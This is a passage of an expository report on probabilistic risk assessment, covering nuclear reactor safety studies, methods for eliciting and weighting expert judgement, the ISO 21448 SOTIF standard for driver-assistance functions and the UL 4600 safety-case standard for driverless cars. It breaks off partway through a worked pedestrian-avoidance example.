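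Engineers testing a German reactor had found its whole shutdown system out of action, and this single observation turned out to be more useful. One such failure in 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience, with monthly tests and about six occasions a year when the system might be needed, gave a failure probability of roughly 6 in 100,000 per demand. This was four or five times the study's estimate. For data this poor, Lewis and colleagues recommended giving an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number, provided the bounds were close enough together to be useful.

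Lewis and colleagues did not object to expert opinion as such. They pointed out that racecourse odds are also opinions, and over many races they match the results remarkably well. The experts in Rasmussen's study had estimated the chances of individual steps towards a core melt, usually steps they knew from experience, rather than simply guessing the chance of the melt itself. Lewis and colleagues were more worried about steps nobody had experience of, such as the bursting of a reactor's pressure vessel.

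The industry disputed part of this. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study had most likely overstated the risk, by a factor of 12. But it also argued that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13, so the two sides agreed on that point. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and warned against uncritical use of the study's absolute figures.

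### Three Mile Island

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying cooling water to the steam generators stopped at a reactor on Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, but an unauthorised maintenance procedure had left the backup pumps unable to deliver water. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open, while the control panel indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. The operators misread what was happening and turned off pumps that the core needed, and part of the fuel melted. The containment held, and little radioactivity reached the public.

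The accident confirmed several of the study's main findings. It started as an ordinary disturbance, turned into a small leak and became serious through human error. Six months earlier, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC paid too little attention to all three in its research and regulation. Regulators and designers had concentrated instead on the large pipe break, which needs different pumps and leaves the operators much less to do. The study had also predicted that a containment would usually hold after severe core damage.

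But the study's trees did not include this accident. The pressurised-water reactor it analysed was the one at Surry in Virginia, which came from another manufacturer and had different steam generators. According to Bartel, the Surry analysis included no case in which operators misread an instrument and shut off pumps they needed. Listing everything a confused person might do is much harder than listing the ways a valve can fail. After the accident, industry and the NRC both began research programmes on human error.

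### Predicted and observed melts

When Lewis and colleagues wrote, large commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. By the rule of three, that record supports only a claim of fewer than one melt in 100 reactor-years, so it could hardly test an estimate of one in 20,000. Power reactors around the world have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, about 5,000 of them in the United States. Three accidents have melted the cores of large commercial reactors: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986, and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, where three cores melted.

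| What we count | Core melts | Observed rate, per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 22% |
| World, Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
| World, each reactor separately | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |

The American record is consistent with the prediction but is only a weak test of it. The world record suggests that the estimate of core melts was too low, perhaps by a factor of three to five, which is still within the study's stated margin. The comparison is rough because Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design unlike any that Rasmussen's team had examined, many reactors have become safer since 1975, and the table leaves out partial melts in smaller early reactors, such as Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966.

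The last figure in the table is also misleading, because it treats the Fukushima melts as independent when one tsunami caused all three. The wave knocked out the emergency power after the earthquake had cut the outside supply. WASH-1400 had identified a total loss of power as an important route to a melt, and the NRC issued a rule on it in 1988. The trees included this sequence, but a reactor's exposure to it depends on how often a very large wave reaches the site, which can't be estimated from pump and valve statistics.

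### NUREG-1150: asking experts formally

The NRC's next large study, NUREG-1150, covered five power stations and appeared in final form in December 1990. By then the NRC had fifteen more years of research and operating data on the early parts of an accident. It knew much less about what happens inside a reactor once the core is melting, since a full-scale experiment would mean destroying a reactor. The NRC therefore turned to panels of specialists for questions about this later stage.

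In Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks*, one panel considered six questions about events inside the reactor vessel. One was whether hot gas would burst a main coolant pipe before the molten core broke through the vessel. The order matters because a burst pipe lowers the pressure, and a core that breaks out at low pressure is less likely to damage the containment. Another question was whether the heat would rupture tubes in the steam generators, which could let radioactivity bypass the containment. Other panels estimated the pressure on the containment, the pressure at which it would fail, and how much radioactive material would get out. For some questions about the frequency of core damage, Sandia used the project's own staff as the panel.

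A first draft in 1987 drew criticism for how it used expert opinion. Hora and Iman's *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis* (1989) describes how the NRC's contractors responded by adopting explicit principles. The contractors chose experts to represent different opinions, including people from laboratories, universities and industry, and trained them to express beliefs as probabilities and avoid common biases, above all giving ranges that are too narrow. The experts heard presentations on each question, studied it and ran their own calculations, then met again to discuss their findings. Each expert then gave a probability distribution in a private interview with an analyst and had to explain the reasoning for the record.

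The project combined the experts' answers by averaging their probability distributions with equal weights. If one expert thinks a pipe will certainly burst and another thinks it certainly won't, the average is 50%, and the disagreement stays visible in the final range. The overall results were similar to WASH-1400's but somewhat more favourable to the plants. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150*, a paper from three of the institutions involved, counts the elicitation procedure among the study's major contributions.

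The choice of average can matter as much as the choice of experts. If two experts put the probability of an event at 0.01 and 0.99, the ordinary average is 0.5, as Colson and Cooke point out in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017). The geometric mean, the square-root method Rasmussen's team used for the control rods, is about 0.1, and the harmonic mean is 0.02. *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report* (Brothers, 2005) examined a later NRC elicitation on how often reactor pipes break, set out several ways of combining the experts' answers, and recommended a sensitivity analysis.

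### Discussion among experts: Delphi, IDEA and SSHAC

Weighting the experts' estimates equally does not resolve their disagreements. Other procedures let the experts respond to one another before their estimates are combined, in the hope that some of the disagreement is misunderstanding.

In the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, a coordinator sends the same question to each expert separately. The experts reply with an estimate and their reasons. The coordinator circulates the replies without names, and everyone may revise their estimate. This continues for several rounds, until the estimates converge or stop changing. If they still differ, the coordinator can average the last round. Anonymity keeps a famous professor or a forceful speaker from dominating, but experts may still move towards the middle simply because most of the others are there.

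The IDEA protocol, developed at the University of Melbourne, has four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first answers alone, giving the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and then how confident they are that the true value lies between the two limits. The experts then see everyone's anonymous answers and discuss them with a facilitator to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence. They don't have to agree. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst averages these second estimates. Asking for the limits before the best guess discourages people from fixing on one number and adding a small margin around it.

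The NRC came to use a more elaborate procedure for earthquakes. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the power industry's research institute each asked panels of experts how often strong shaking would occur at reactor sites in the eastern United States. The two average estimates differed widely at many sites, partly because one Livermore expert used an unusual model of ground motion that raised Livermore's average. The NRC, the Department of Energy and the industry set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to resolve the discrepancy, under Robert Budnitz, who had served on the Lewis review.

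The committee's 1997 report separated roles that earlier panels had mixed. A proponent argues for a particular model. An evaluator weighs all the models and data and tries to represent the full range of views that informed specialists would hold. An integrator builds the final distribution from these evaluations, and independent reviewers check the process. The report also sets out four levels of effort. At the first level, a small team works mainly from published research. At the second, the team also contacts the specialists behind the models. The third adds formal workshops where proponents defend their models in front of the team. At the fourth, a panel of evaluators each produces a separate assessment, and a facilitator combines them.

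SSHAC's procedure deals well with an expert whose odd model dominates an average, because the expert has to defend the model against questions. It is less good at detecting an error shared by the whole profession, since the truth may lie outside the range of informed opinion even when a study represents that range perfectly. Such an error is also hard to detect by observation, because checking the estimate for a 10,000-year earthquake would take thousands of years.

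### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, proposed testing the experts instead. In Cooke's classical model, every expert answers both target questions, which are the questions the study is meant to answer, and calibration questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the calibration questions or will know them soon, but the experts don't. For each question, the expert gives three values that they judge the truth has a 5%, 50% (the median) and 95% chance of falling below. The lowest and highest values form a 90% interval.

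A well-calibrated expert's 90% intervals should contain the true value about nine times in ten. For a set of ten questions, Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, give the probability that such an expert would miss three or more as 0.07, four or more as 0.01, and five or more as 0.002. The probability of missing six or more is only about 0.00015.

The full score, which Cooke calls statistical accuracy, also depends on the medians. It compares the share of true values in each of the expert's four ranges with the expected 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. An expert whose 90% intervals contain nine of ten true values but whose medians are all too low scores about 0.003, because half the true values should have been below the median.

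An expert could score well on accuracy by giving very wide intervals, so the model also scores information, meaning how concentrated the answers are, and multiplies the two scores. If Ann has an accuracy of 0.4 and an information score of 1, and Ben has 0.02 and 2.5, their products are 0.4 and 0.05, and Ann gets 89% of the weight. Ben's narrow intervals cannot make up for being wrong so often. The model normally also sets an accuracy cutoff, chosen to give the best combined result, and gives no weight to anyone below it.

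Colson and Cooke's 2018 review describes a study of invasive species in North America's Great Lakes, in which nine specialists answered 13 calibration questions on matters such as commercial fish catches. All nine had strong qualifications, but their accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. The model gave weight to only two. Weighting all nine equally produced similar central estimates, but the 90% ranges were on average a third wider, and the accuracy score was 0.044, compared with 0.93 for the model's combination.

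### Does weighting by performance work?

Colson and Cooke's 2018 review covers 33 professional studies from 2006 to March 2015, with about 320 experts. Only 87 experts scored above 0.05 on the accuracy of their probabilities, 0.05 being the usual threshold in statistics for rejecting a claim. About a third scored below 0.0001, and in roughly a fifth of the studies no expert scored above 0.05. Most of the experts were overconfident or biased when they stated probabilities about their own field.

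Reputation doesn't identify the good experts. The review cites Burgman and colleagues' analysis of six expert panels, which found that experts' ratings of one another followed years of experience and publications but not performance. This is awkward for standards committees, which normally choose members by these same signs.

Whether performance weights beat equal weights is more controversial. Colson and Cooke (2017) found that performance weights gave a better combined score in 32 of the same 33 studies. But they used the same questions to set the weights and to score the result, which favours performance weights. It is fairer to set the weights with some of the calibration questions and score the result on the rest.

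Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, ran the first such test in 2008 by leaving out one question at a time. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng then found a significant advantage across a set of 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the set to 40. Cooke replied that leaving out one question biases the test against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and it lands heads and tails equally often. Both experts deserve the same weight. If we remove one tail before setting the weights, the first expert looks four times as good, and the combination now gives tails only a 32% chance. We then test it on the tail we removed. Removing a head does the same in the other direction, so the weighted combination does badly every time.

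Colson and Cooke set the experts' weights using 80% of the questions and tested them on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If there were no real difference between the two methods, the chance of so many wins would be about one in a thousand. On average, the combined score with performance weights was about 1.4 times the score with equal weights. In one study, however, equal weights did better whatever the size of the training set.

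Performance weighting's average advantage comes entirely from narrower ranges. On new questions, it gave about twice as much information as equal weighting, but its statistical accuracy was only about three-quarters as high. Colson and Cooke consider this loss small because individual experts' scores differ by factors of thousands. A narrower range is probably worth a small loss of accuracy in a business forecast, but a safety regulator may prefer the wider range because excluding an accident that can happen is the more serious mistake. Cooke also invented the method, and tests by other researchers have given mixed results, so more independent tests would help. There is much clearer evidence that some experts do far better than others and that nobody can tell which ones without testing them.

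### When there is nothing to calibrate on

All this depends on good calibration questions. Colson and Cooke warn against general-knowledge questions, because experts answer them no better than other people and the results don't predict performance in their own field. The questions have to be close enough to the target for the experts' peers to accept the weights. They can come from unpublished data, reports about to appear, or unusual subsets of existing figures. Colson and Cooke think expert judgement is the wrong tool for a field without relevant measurements.

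Reactor specialists can usually test their judgment by predicting something that can be checked, such as the result of a laboratory test on molten metal or next year's count of generators that fail to start. But predicting frequent failures well is weak evidence of skill at predicting very rare ones. An engineer who estimates the generator failures correctly may still overlook the risk of a tsunami. The evidence is even weaker for a technology with no settled theory and few measurements, as in estimates of catastrophic harm from frontier AI.

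Analysts can narrow the gap by breaking the question into smaller parts, as Rasmussen's team did, and testing the experts on the parts that have known answers. A regulator can then see how much of the final figure depends on the untested parts. Where a part has no data and no calibration questions, analysts cannot weight the experts by performance. They can still weight them equally and publish each expert's answer beside the average, or give only bounds, as Lewis and colleagues advised for the control rods. If those bounds run from one in a million to one in a trillion, a regulator cannot rely on a probability and has to return to the older methods of assuming that the rods fail and requiring a second way to stop the reactor.

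## Driver assistance: the SOTIF standard, ISO 21448

In the 2010s, car makers had a milder version of the reactor designers' problem. They were selling cars that used cameras and radar to brake, steer or keep their distance by themselves. Ordinary cars had a crash history of more than a century, but these functions had hardly any field failure history of their own. The industry's main standard for electronic safety also didn't cover one of the main ways these functions could go wrong.

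### Dangerous without a fault

ISO 26262 deals with faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed chip or a programming mistake, that stop a system from doing what its designers specified.

An automatic emergency brake can be dangerous even when every part works as specified. If its radar receives a strong echo from a road sign, the software may mistake the sign for a stopped car and brake hard on an open motorway. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019) gives several similar examples. A heavy woollen coat can interfere with an ultrasonic sensor. Software may recognise a person on a skateboard as a pedestrian, then discard the result because pedestrians don't move that fast. The optical illusion of a child running into the road, painted in some places to slow drivers down, could also fool a camera.

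Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) means the absence of unreasonable risk from shortcomings like these. It also covers misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, such as when a driver stops watching the road because the car steers so well. It does not cover hacking or deliberate tampering.

ISO 21448 also excludes airbags, dynamic stability control and other functions that engineers have well-established, trusted ways to design and test. It is therefore meant for functions with which engineers have little experience.

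### A specification before a standard

ISO's working group TC 22/SC 32/WG 8 started work on the standard in 2016, according to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023). In January 2019 ISO published a 54-page publicly available specification, a provisional document that needs only a simple majority for approval. The group planned to develop a full standard over the next three years, according to *Development of the ISO 21448* (Schnellbach and Griessnig, 2019).

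They describe the technology as very new, with risks that no international standard had yet addressed as a whole. The group probably chose a specification to give car makers some guidance while it worked on the harder cases. The 2019 scope fits this explanation, since it concentrates on emergency braking and on levels 1 and 2 of the usual driving automation scale, which runs from 0 to 5. At these levels the car may steer and control its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. Developers of more automated cars could also use the document, though ISO warned that they might need additional measures.

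National bodies voted on ISO's draft of the full standard between 20 January and 14 April 2021, and ISO published the 181-page standard in June 2022. The foreword to *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) lists the main changes. The scope now includes all levels of automation up to 5, where the car drives itself everywhere. The drafters reworked the definitions and expanded the guidance, and the annexes now fill about two-thirds of the document. A new clause covers what manufacturers must do after customers start using the function, including monitoring it for problems.

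In 2019 ISO treated the acceptance criterion and the validation target as almost the same thing, but in 2022 it separated them, which matters for the calculations below. An acceptance criterion might be one accident per so many kilometres. A validation target is a test result that supports the criterion, such as a certain number of hours without dangerous behaviour.

ISO marked the standard for revision in October 2025. The second edition reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, and its scope has not changed so far.

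### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO sorts driving scenarios into four areas, depending on whether the developer knows about them and whether the system handles them safely. For an emergency brake they might look like this:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the car brakes for a stationary car, as tests have shown | Area 2: the car brakes for a manhole cover, and the engineers know it |
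| Unknown | Area 4: a situation nobody has tested, which the car would handle well | Area 3: an object nobody has thought of will make the car brake |

The manhole cover's echo is a triggering event, a specific condition on the road that starts a potentially dangerous reaction. (ISO has called this a triggering condition since 2022.) Whether anyone gets hurt also depends on whether another car is close behind and whether its driver can stop in time.

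Development should shrink areas 2 and 3. Engineers first specify the function and work out what harm it could do. If false braking could hurt someone, they set a limit on how often it may happen and look for events that could trigger it. They start with the sensors' known weaknesses and look for situations that would expose them. They also go through lists of weather conditions, road layouts and driver behaviour to find weaknesses nobody had noticed.

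For each triggering event, the engineers decide whether the system's response is acceptable. The probability of a hazardous event must be below the target, and no situation may be systematically dangerous. A system that brakes hard every time a car crosses a particular bridge would fail the second condition, even if most drivers never cross that bridge. If the response is unacceptable, the engineers can improve the sensors, limit the braking force, switch the function off in certain conditions, or return control to the driver. They then update the specification and repeat the analysis.

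Once no further changes seem necessary, the engineers test the known scenarios, mostly on tracks and in simulation, and drive on public roads to look for unknown ones. Any unsafe scenario they find there moves from area 3 to area 2, and they deal with it as before.

A review before release ends in acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. ISO recommends acceptance if the tests covered all the specified uses, the car can fall back to a safe state when necessary, and sufficient testing revealed no unintended behaviour that could lead to a hazardous event. If such behaviour did appear, the verdict can still be conditional acceptance if the developer shows by a specified date that the risk is not unreasonable. Otherwise the verdict is rejection. The 2019 text does not require an outside body to make this decision.

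### Only the objectives bind

Each of the eight main clauses of the 2019 specification opens with a short list of objectives, and only these lists are binding. The tables of test methods, the worked examples and even the release verdicts are guidance. A company can claim compliance by listing the objectives and arguing that it has achieved them.

The most important objective is a goal-based rule. Developers must show that the function causes no unreasonable level of risk in real use, but can choose their own sensors, simulations and test routes. Most of the other objectives are closer to process rules, such as identifying hazards systematically and defining a test strategy. Developers also propose and justify their own acceptance criterion, whereas for reactors the regulator set the temperature limit for the fuel tubes.

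*When and How Severely* (2026) illustrates such an argument for a driving system based on machine learning. The goal is that the car's planned path stays acceptable when its sensor data are noisy. The evidence is a separate noise limit for each of six driving scenarios and a cap on the rate of severe failures. A single limit for all six would have been stricter than necessary in four of them. A prescriptive standard with one fixed noise limit would have ruled out this solution.

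This freedom suits a technology that changes quickly, but it gives an assessor less to check. Putze and colleagues of the German Aerospace Center found the binding parts of the 2022 standard abstract and sparse compared with other safety standards. No clause they examined requires developers to quantify risk, even though ISO's examples of acceptance criteria are mostly numerical. Under ISO 26262, developers grade each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often people are exposed, and how easily they can control the situation. The initial risk evaluation in ISO 21448 covers only whether harm is possible and whether people can generally control the situation.

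They also found that the definitions are circular. The standard defines a hazard in terms of "hazardous behaviour", which it never defines, and the terms that might explain hazardous behaviour depend on it in turn. So even SOTIF has no clear definition. This is easy to fix, and they suggest defining hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a potential source of harm. A more serious problem is that the standard doesn't require companies to quantify risk, so two companies could both comply while accepting very different risks.

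ISO 21448 is voluntary, but regulators have given it some legal weight. Putze and colleagues note that a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires auditors to be competent in the standard, and that German rules on autonomous vehicles accept compliance with it as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

### A mileage target for false braking

ISO gives an example of how a developer might set a limit in an annex to the 2019 specification. An emergency brake reduces rear-end collisions by stopping the car when the driver reacts too late, but it can also cause them by braking for no reason. ISO estimates how far a test fleet should drive without a false braking event before release.

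The developer first simulates two cars travelling at the same speed on a straight road when the front car brakes without cause. The developer runs the simulation many times, drawing the following driver's reaction time and the gap between the cars from known distributions, and counts how often the cars collide.

The developer then uses traffic statistics to find how far people drive, on average, between rear-end collisions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has 30 million cars, each car covers 13,000 kilometres a year, and drivers have 50,000 rear-end collisions a year. The cars travel 390 billion kilometres in total, or 7.8 million for each collision. If 10% of false brakings in the simulation cause a crash, the target is one false braking every 780,000 kilometres, which would cause one crash every 7.8 million kilometres.

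ISO adds an assurance coefficient when calculating the distance between collisions, before applying the simulation result, to keep the target from being too low. This could happen, for example, because some collisions in the statistics occurred after a driver braked for a good reason. A coefficient that increased that distance by half would also increase the target by half, to 1.17 million kilometres. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that the 2022 version uses two factors, one as a general safety margin and one to correct for justified braking.

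Developers repeat the calculation for each speed limit, because both the number of collisions and the chance of causing one vary with speed. They also plan the test drives to include different conditions. ISO's sample plan has 35% of the driving at night and 5% in fog. (Its percentages for weather add up to only 97.)

Twenty cars each driving 500 kilometres a day would cover 780,000 kilometres in 78 days. The test is practical because it counts false brakings, most of which hurt nobody. Comparing deaths would require hundreds of millions of miles.

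But a clean run of exactly the target distance, 780,000 kilometres, supports the claim with only 63% confidence, by the formula behind the rule of three. For 95%, the fleet needs about 2.3 million kilometres, or 234 days. ISO gives this formula in a separate annex, but suggests in the braking example that the crash simulation may already be cautious enough to make a further statistical margin unnecessary. An assessor would need evidence that the simulation is that cautious.

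Meeting the target also doesn't guarantee fewer collisions. A car that only just met it would cause crashes by false braking as often as ordinary drivers run into the car ahead. The total would rise unless the emergency brake prevented all of the ordinary collisions, which, as Betschinske and colleagues point out, it typically can't. They suggest another correction factor for this. If the brake prevents half of the ordinary collisions, the target has to double to 1.56 million kilometres to keep the total from rising.

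The failure history in this calculation comes from human drivers, for whom crash figures are plentiful. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Systems*, a rule from the American road safety regulator, reports nearly 2.2 million police-reported rear-end crashes in the United States in 2019. *Mileage Accumulation Target Identification* (2026) applies a similar method to heavy trucks in India, using national accident data. These records help to set an acceptance criterion by showing the collision rate the public lives with. Developers still need testing to learn how often a radar will misidentify a road sign as a car, because human drivers don't make that error and so their crash records don't capture it.

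### Shortcuts and their assumptions

The 2022 standard includes a more general version of the calculation. The tolerable rate of false braking equals the tolerable rate of harm divided by the product of three probabilities: that circumstances are dangerous when the car brakes, that nobody can then avoid an accident, and that the accident is severe enough to count. If all three are one half, the car may brake falsely eight times as often as the harm may occur.

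Putze and colleagues object that several kinds of behaviour can cause the same harm, so they have to share one allowance. If two functions each used the whole allowance, together they would cause twice the tolerable harm. The probabilities also depend on the system. A car that drives itself only in traffic jams will be behind a truck more often than other cars are, so general traffic data may understate its exposure to falling loads.

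Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce the test distance. One is to count a more frequent event that comes before false braking. An emergency brake may wrongly predict a collision many times for each time it brakes, because it checks other conditions before braking. If one wrong prediction in twenty led to braking, a developer could replace the target of 780,000 kilometres per false braking with 39,000 kilometres per wrong prediction. But the developer must establish the one-in-twenty figure for the current software. Recordings from older cars can help only if they lead to the same pattern of wrong predictions.

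Each of the ten methods had gaps or other substantial drawbacks, and none could fully replace road testing. Several depend on evidence that a new system lacks, such as proof that two sensors fail independently or that a simulator is realistic.

### Principles for accepting risk

A developer still has to explain why a given level of risk is acceptable, and in 2019 ISO named two principles for doing so. GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires that the remaining risk of a new system not be significantly higher than that of existing systems with similar functions and hazards. ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", requires developers to reduce risk until further reduction would cost too much for the benefit.

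GAMAB applies to total risk, so a car maker may accept more risk from one hazard if it reduces the risk from others by enough. This is sensible for emergency braking, because a system designed never to brake by mistake would be useless. But the added risk may fall on people who don't benefit, such as a following driver who did not buy the system and is injured when it brakes by mistake. ISO's rule against systematically dangerous situations limits such trade-offs, and in 2022 ISO extended it to unreasonable risks for specific road users.

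Under the "at least as good" principle, a new kind of system may have only a human driver to be compared with. ISO suggests ALARP for new technologies without established good practice, but a developer still needs a risk estimate to judge whether a reduction is worth its cost. The 2022 standard adds two more principles. Positive risk balance requires the system to prevent more harm than it causes. Minimum endogenous mortality compares the added risk with the lowest natural death rate of any age group. Each principle needs a benchmark, and the choice of benchmark can change the result considerably.

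### The beverage can

ISO also gives a short example that applies the whole procedure to an emergency brake. The engineers find that manhole covers, tunnels and beverage cans can return radar echoes that look like obstacles. They limit the strength or duration of the braking, then test the known cases on a track, in simulation or on long drives. They eliminate all of these cases except a moving beverage can, for which the car still brakes.

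The engineers leave this known hazard in the product because they assume a car will very rarely meet a moving can. The example contains no estimate of how often cans roll across roads and no source for the assumption.

On the invented figures above, if every moving can caused a false braking, a car could meet one at most once every 780,000 kilometres, or once in 60 years at 13,000 kilometres a year. A driver who met one every ten years would have false brakings at six times the target rate. But limiting the braking also makes each mistake less dangerous. If only 1% of the gentler brakings caused a crash, instead of 10%, one can every six years would be tolerable. The engineers' decision may well be right, but it depends on how often cars meet moving cans and how often the gentler braking causes a crash. The engineers could measure both, but the example gives neither figure.

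### How large is the unknown?

The can belongs to area 2, where someone can look at it and make a decision. Area 3 is harder. In 2019, ISO wanted developers to argue that area 3 was "sufficiently small", and critics reasonably ask how anyone can measure a set of scenarios that nobody knows about. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a research review, notes that the 2022 standard gives no figures for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios. Instead, the standard offers 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk, up from 12 in 2019.

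In 2022 ISO clarified that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not the risk they pose. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), developers must show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown scenarios is low. This partly answers the criticism, because a developer can estimate how often a car will meet an unknown danger without knowing how many such dangers exist.

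The rate of new discoveries provides such an estimate. ISO's 2019 annex on validation contains a simple version, a curve of the average distance between unintended behaviours. The distance grows as engineers fix problems, drops when they add a feature, and eventually reaches the target. The Good–Turing method, which biologists use to estimate how many species they have missed, separates new problems from repeated ones. It divides the number of kinds of event recorded exactly once in a test by the distance driven, to estimate how often the car will meet kinds not yet recorded. If many kinds have appeared only once, many others have probably not appeared at all.

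Two invented cars show the difference this can make. Both have a triggering event once in 10,000 kilometres on average, and both drive a million kilometres in testing:

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of triggering event | 10 | 10,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | Every 100,000 km | Every 100 million km |
| Kinds found in the test | 10 | About 100 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | Almost certainly 0 | About 99 |
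| Estimated rate of unseen kinds | Near zero | About one per 10,000 km |

If the engineers fix everything they have found, car A has no triggering events left and car B still has 99% of its own. Counting only the fixes would make car B's test look more productive, because they found ten times as many triggering events in it.

Car B illustrates a concern raised in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020). If dangerous situations have a heavy tail, meaning that a great many rare ones together account for a large share of the risk, finding enough of them may never be practical. A discovery-rate estimate would reveal this problem but would not help find the missing scenarios. The developer would have to make the system safer against whole classes of unexpected situations, perhaps by adding a second type of sensor or limiting the braking force.

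The estimate also depends on somebody noticing each event and deciding which events are of the same kind. An engineer who counts all metallic echoes as one kind will get a more reassuring estimate than one who separates them. Software updates and unfamiliar conditions make the estimate less reliable, as they do with any test mileage. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of object detection by laser sensors, found that none of the earlier work it reviewed had examined whether a performance target met in one condition is also met in another.

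Some researchers try to reduce area 3 more efficiently. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) uses a Bayesian network, a model of how conditions affect one another's probabilities. When the sensors' results differ from the model's predictions by more than chance would explain, experts look for a condition that the model lacks and add it. This may reveal triggering conditions before they cause an accident, but it doesn't show how many remain undiscovered.

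Some will therefore appear only after release. The clause on operation, added in 2022, requires manufacturers to monitor their cars in use and check whether the risk estimate they made at release was accurate. An attentive driver can correct many of the driver-assistance mistakes that turn up in this period, but can do little about sudden false braking.

At higher levels of automation there may be no driver to do so, and the mileage calculation also becomes impractical. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of another ISO document, ISO/TS 5083, which suggests that level 3 cars, whose drivers may look away until the car signals them to take over, need about as much road testing as current level 2 systems. Under the braking annex's method, level 3 cars would need far more, a distance that Betschinske and colleagues consider infeasible.

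## Driverless cars: UL 4600 and the safety case

A driverless car has no driver to correct its mistakes, and its developer can't drive enough test miles to prove it safe before release. UL 4600, the car industry's first standard for fully autonomous vehicles, requires the developer to write a safety case instead. The standard comes from the American organisation Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose standards arm is now called UL Standards & Engagement.

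### Drafting the standard

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, the first recorded traffic death involving an autonomous vehicle. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* traces UL 4600 to a UL event the following month. Mike Wagner, who ran the safety firm Edge Case Research, gave a talk there, and UL's Deborah Prince began discussing a standard with him. Philip Koopman, the firm's chief technology officer and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, led the technical drafting.

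UL introduced a first draft in March 2019 and a review draft that October. After interested parties submitted hundreds of comments, a panel of 31 experts voted on the text. The members came from developers such as Uber, Aurora and Argo AI, as well as Nissan, Intel, the insurer Liberty Mutual, the US Department of Transportation, several universities and a consumer group, the Center for Auto Safety. Waymo was not on the panel. UL published the standard on 1 April 2020, less than two years after Wagner's talk. In a podcast interview, Center for Auto Safety's *UL 4600*, Prince doubted that the panel could have agreed on prescriptive rules even in five years, because every company was using different technology in different conditions.

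The second edition, published in March 2022, revised the requirements on safety cases, hazards, sensors and the tracking of objects, and added one that occupants must be able to get out safely on demand (UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, 2022). UL had started a separate standard for lorries but dropped it because the panel found that lorries differed too little from cars (UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published*). The third edition, published in March 2023 and still the latest, added examples for lorries and more guidance on what happens after a crash.

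### Claims, prompts and assessors

Most of UL 4600's nearly 300 pages list things the developer has to consider, such as lightning striking a moving car or black tyre marks on a freshly paved black road. Koopman describes the list as a long series of "Did you think of that?" questions. The standard requires a few working documents, such as a log of hazards, but doesn't prescribe sensors, software or a design process.

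Each clause sets a requirement, followed by more detailed items called prompts. UL grades the prompts as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended, according to how binding they are. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) lists a fifth label, "pitfall", for known mistakes.

A developer can leave out a topic that doesn't apply to its vehicle. It can also exclude a difficult condition from the operational design domain, but must then argue that the exclusion is safe. UL (2023) uses snow as an example. A company that excludes snow still has to deal with snow that nobody forecast. It might argue that the car can stop in its lane, and show from weather records that this will happen too rarely to add much risk. A company that excludes unpaved roads has to explain how it will learn of a paved road that workers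 have stripped for resurfacing.

The development team first assesses the technical content of its own safety case. An independent assessor then mainly checks that the case is complete and that each claim can be traced to its evidence. The assessor's report records how far the developer has met the standard but does not reveal the safety case.

UL (2020) states that UL 4600 defines no performance criteria and no acceptable level of risk. As *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains, the standard defines "safe" as having an acceptable remaining risk according to the safety case, so the people who write the case decide what "safe" means.

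### A worked claim: avoiding pedestrians

A developer might claim that its car avoids pedestrians. UL Standards & Engagement's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023) divides such a claim into two, that the car steers around pedestrians it has detected and that it stops if it can't steer around them. Both depend on detection, so the developer also needs to claim that the car detects pedestrians in time.

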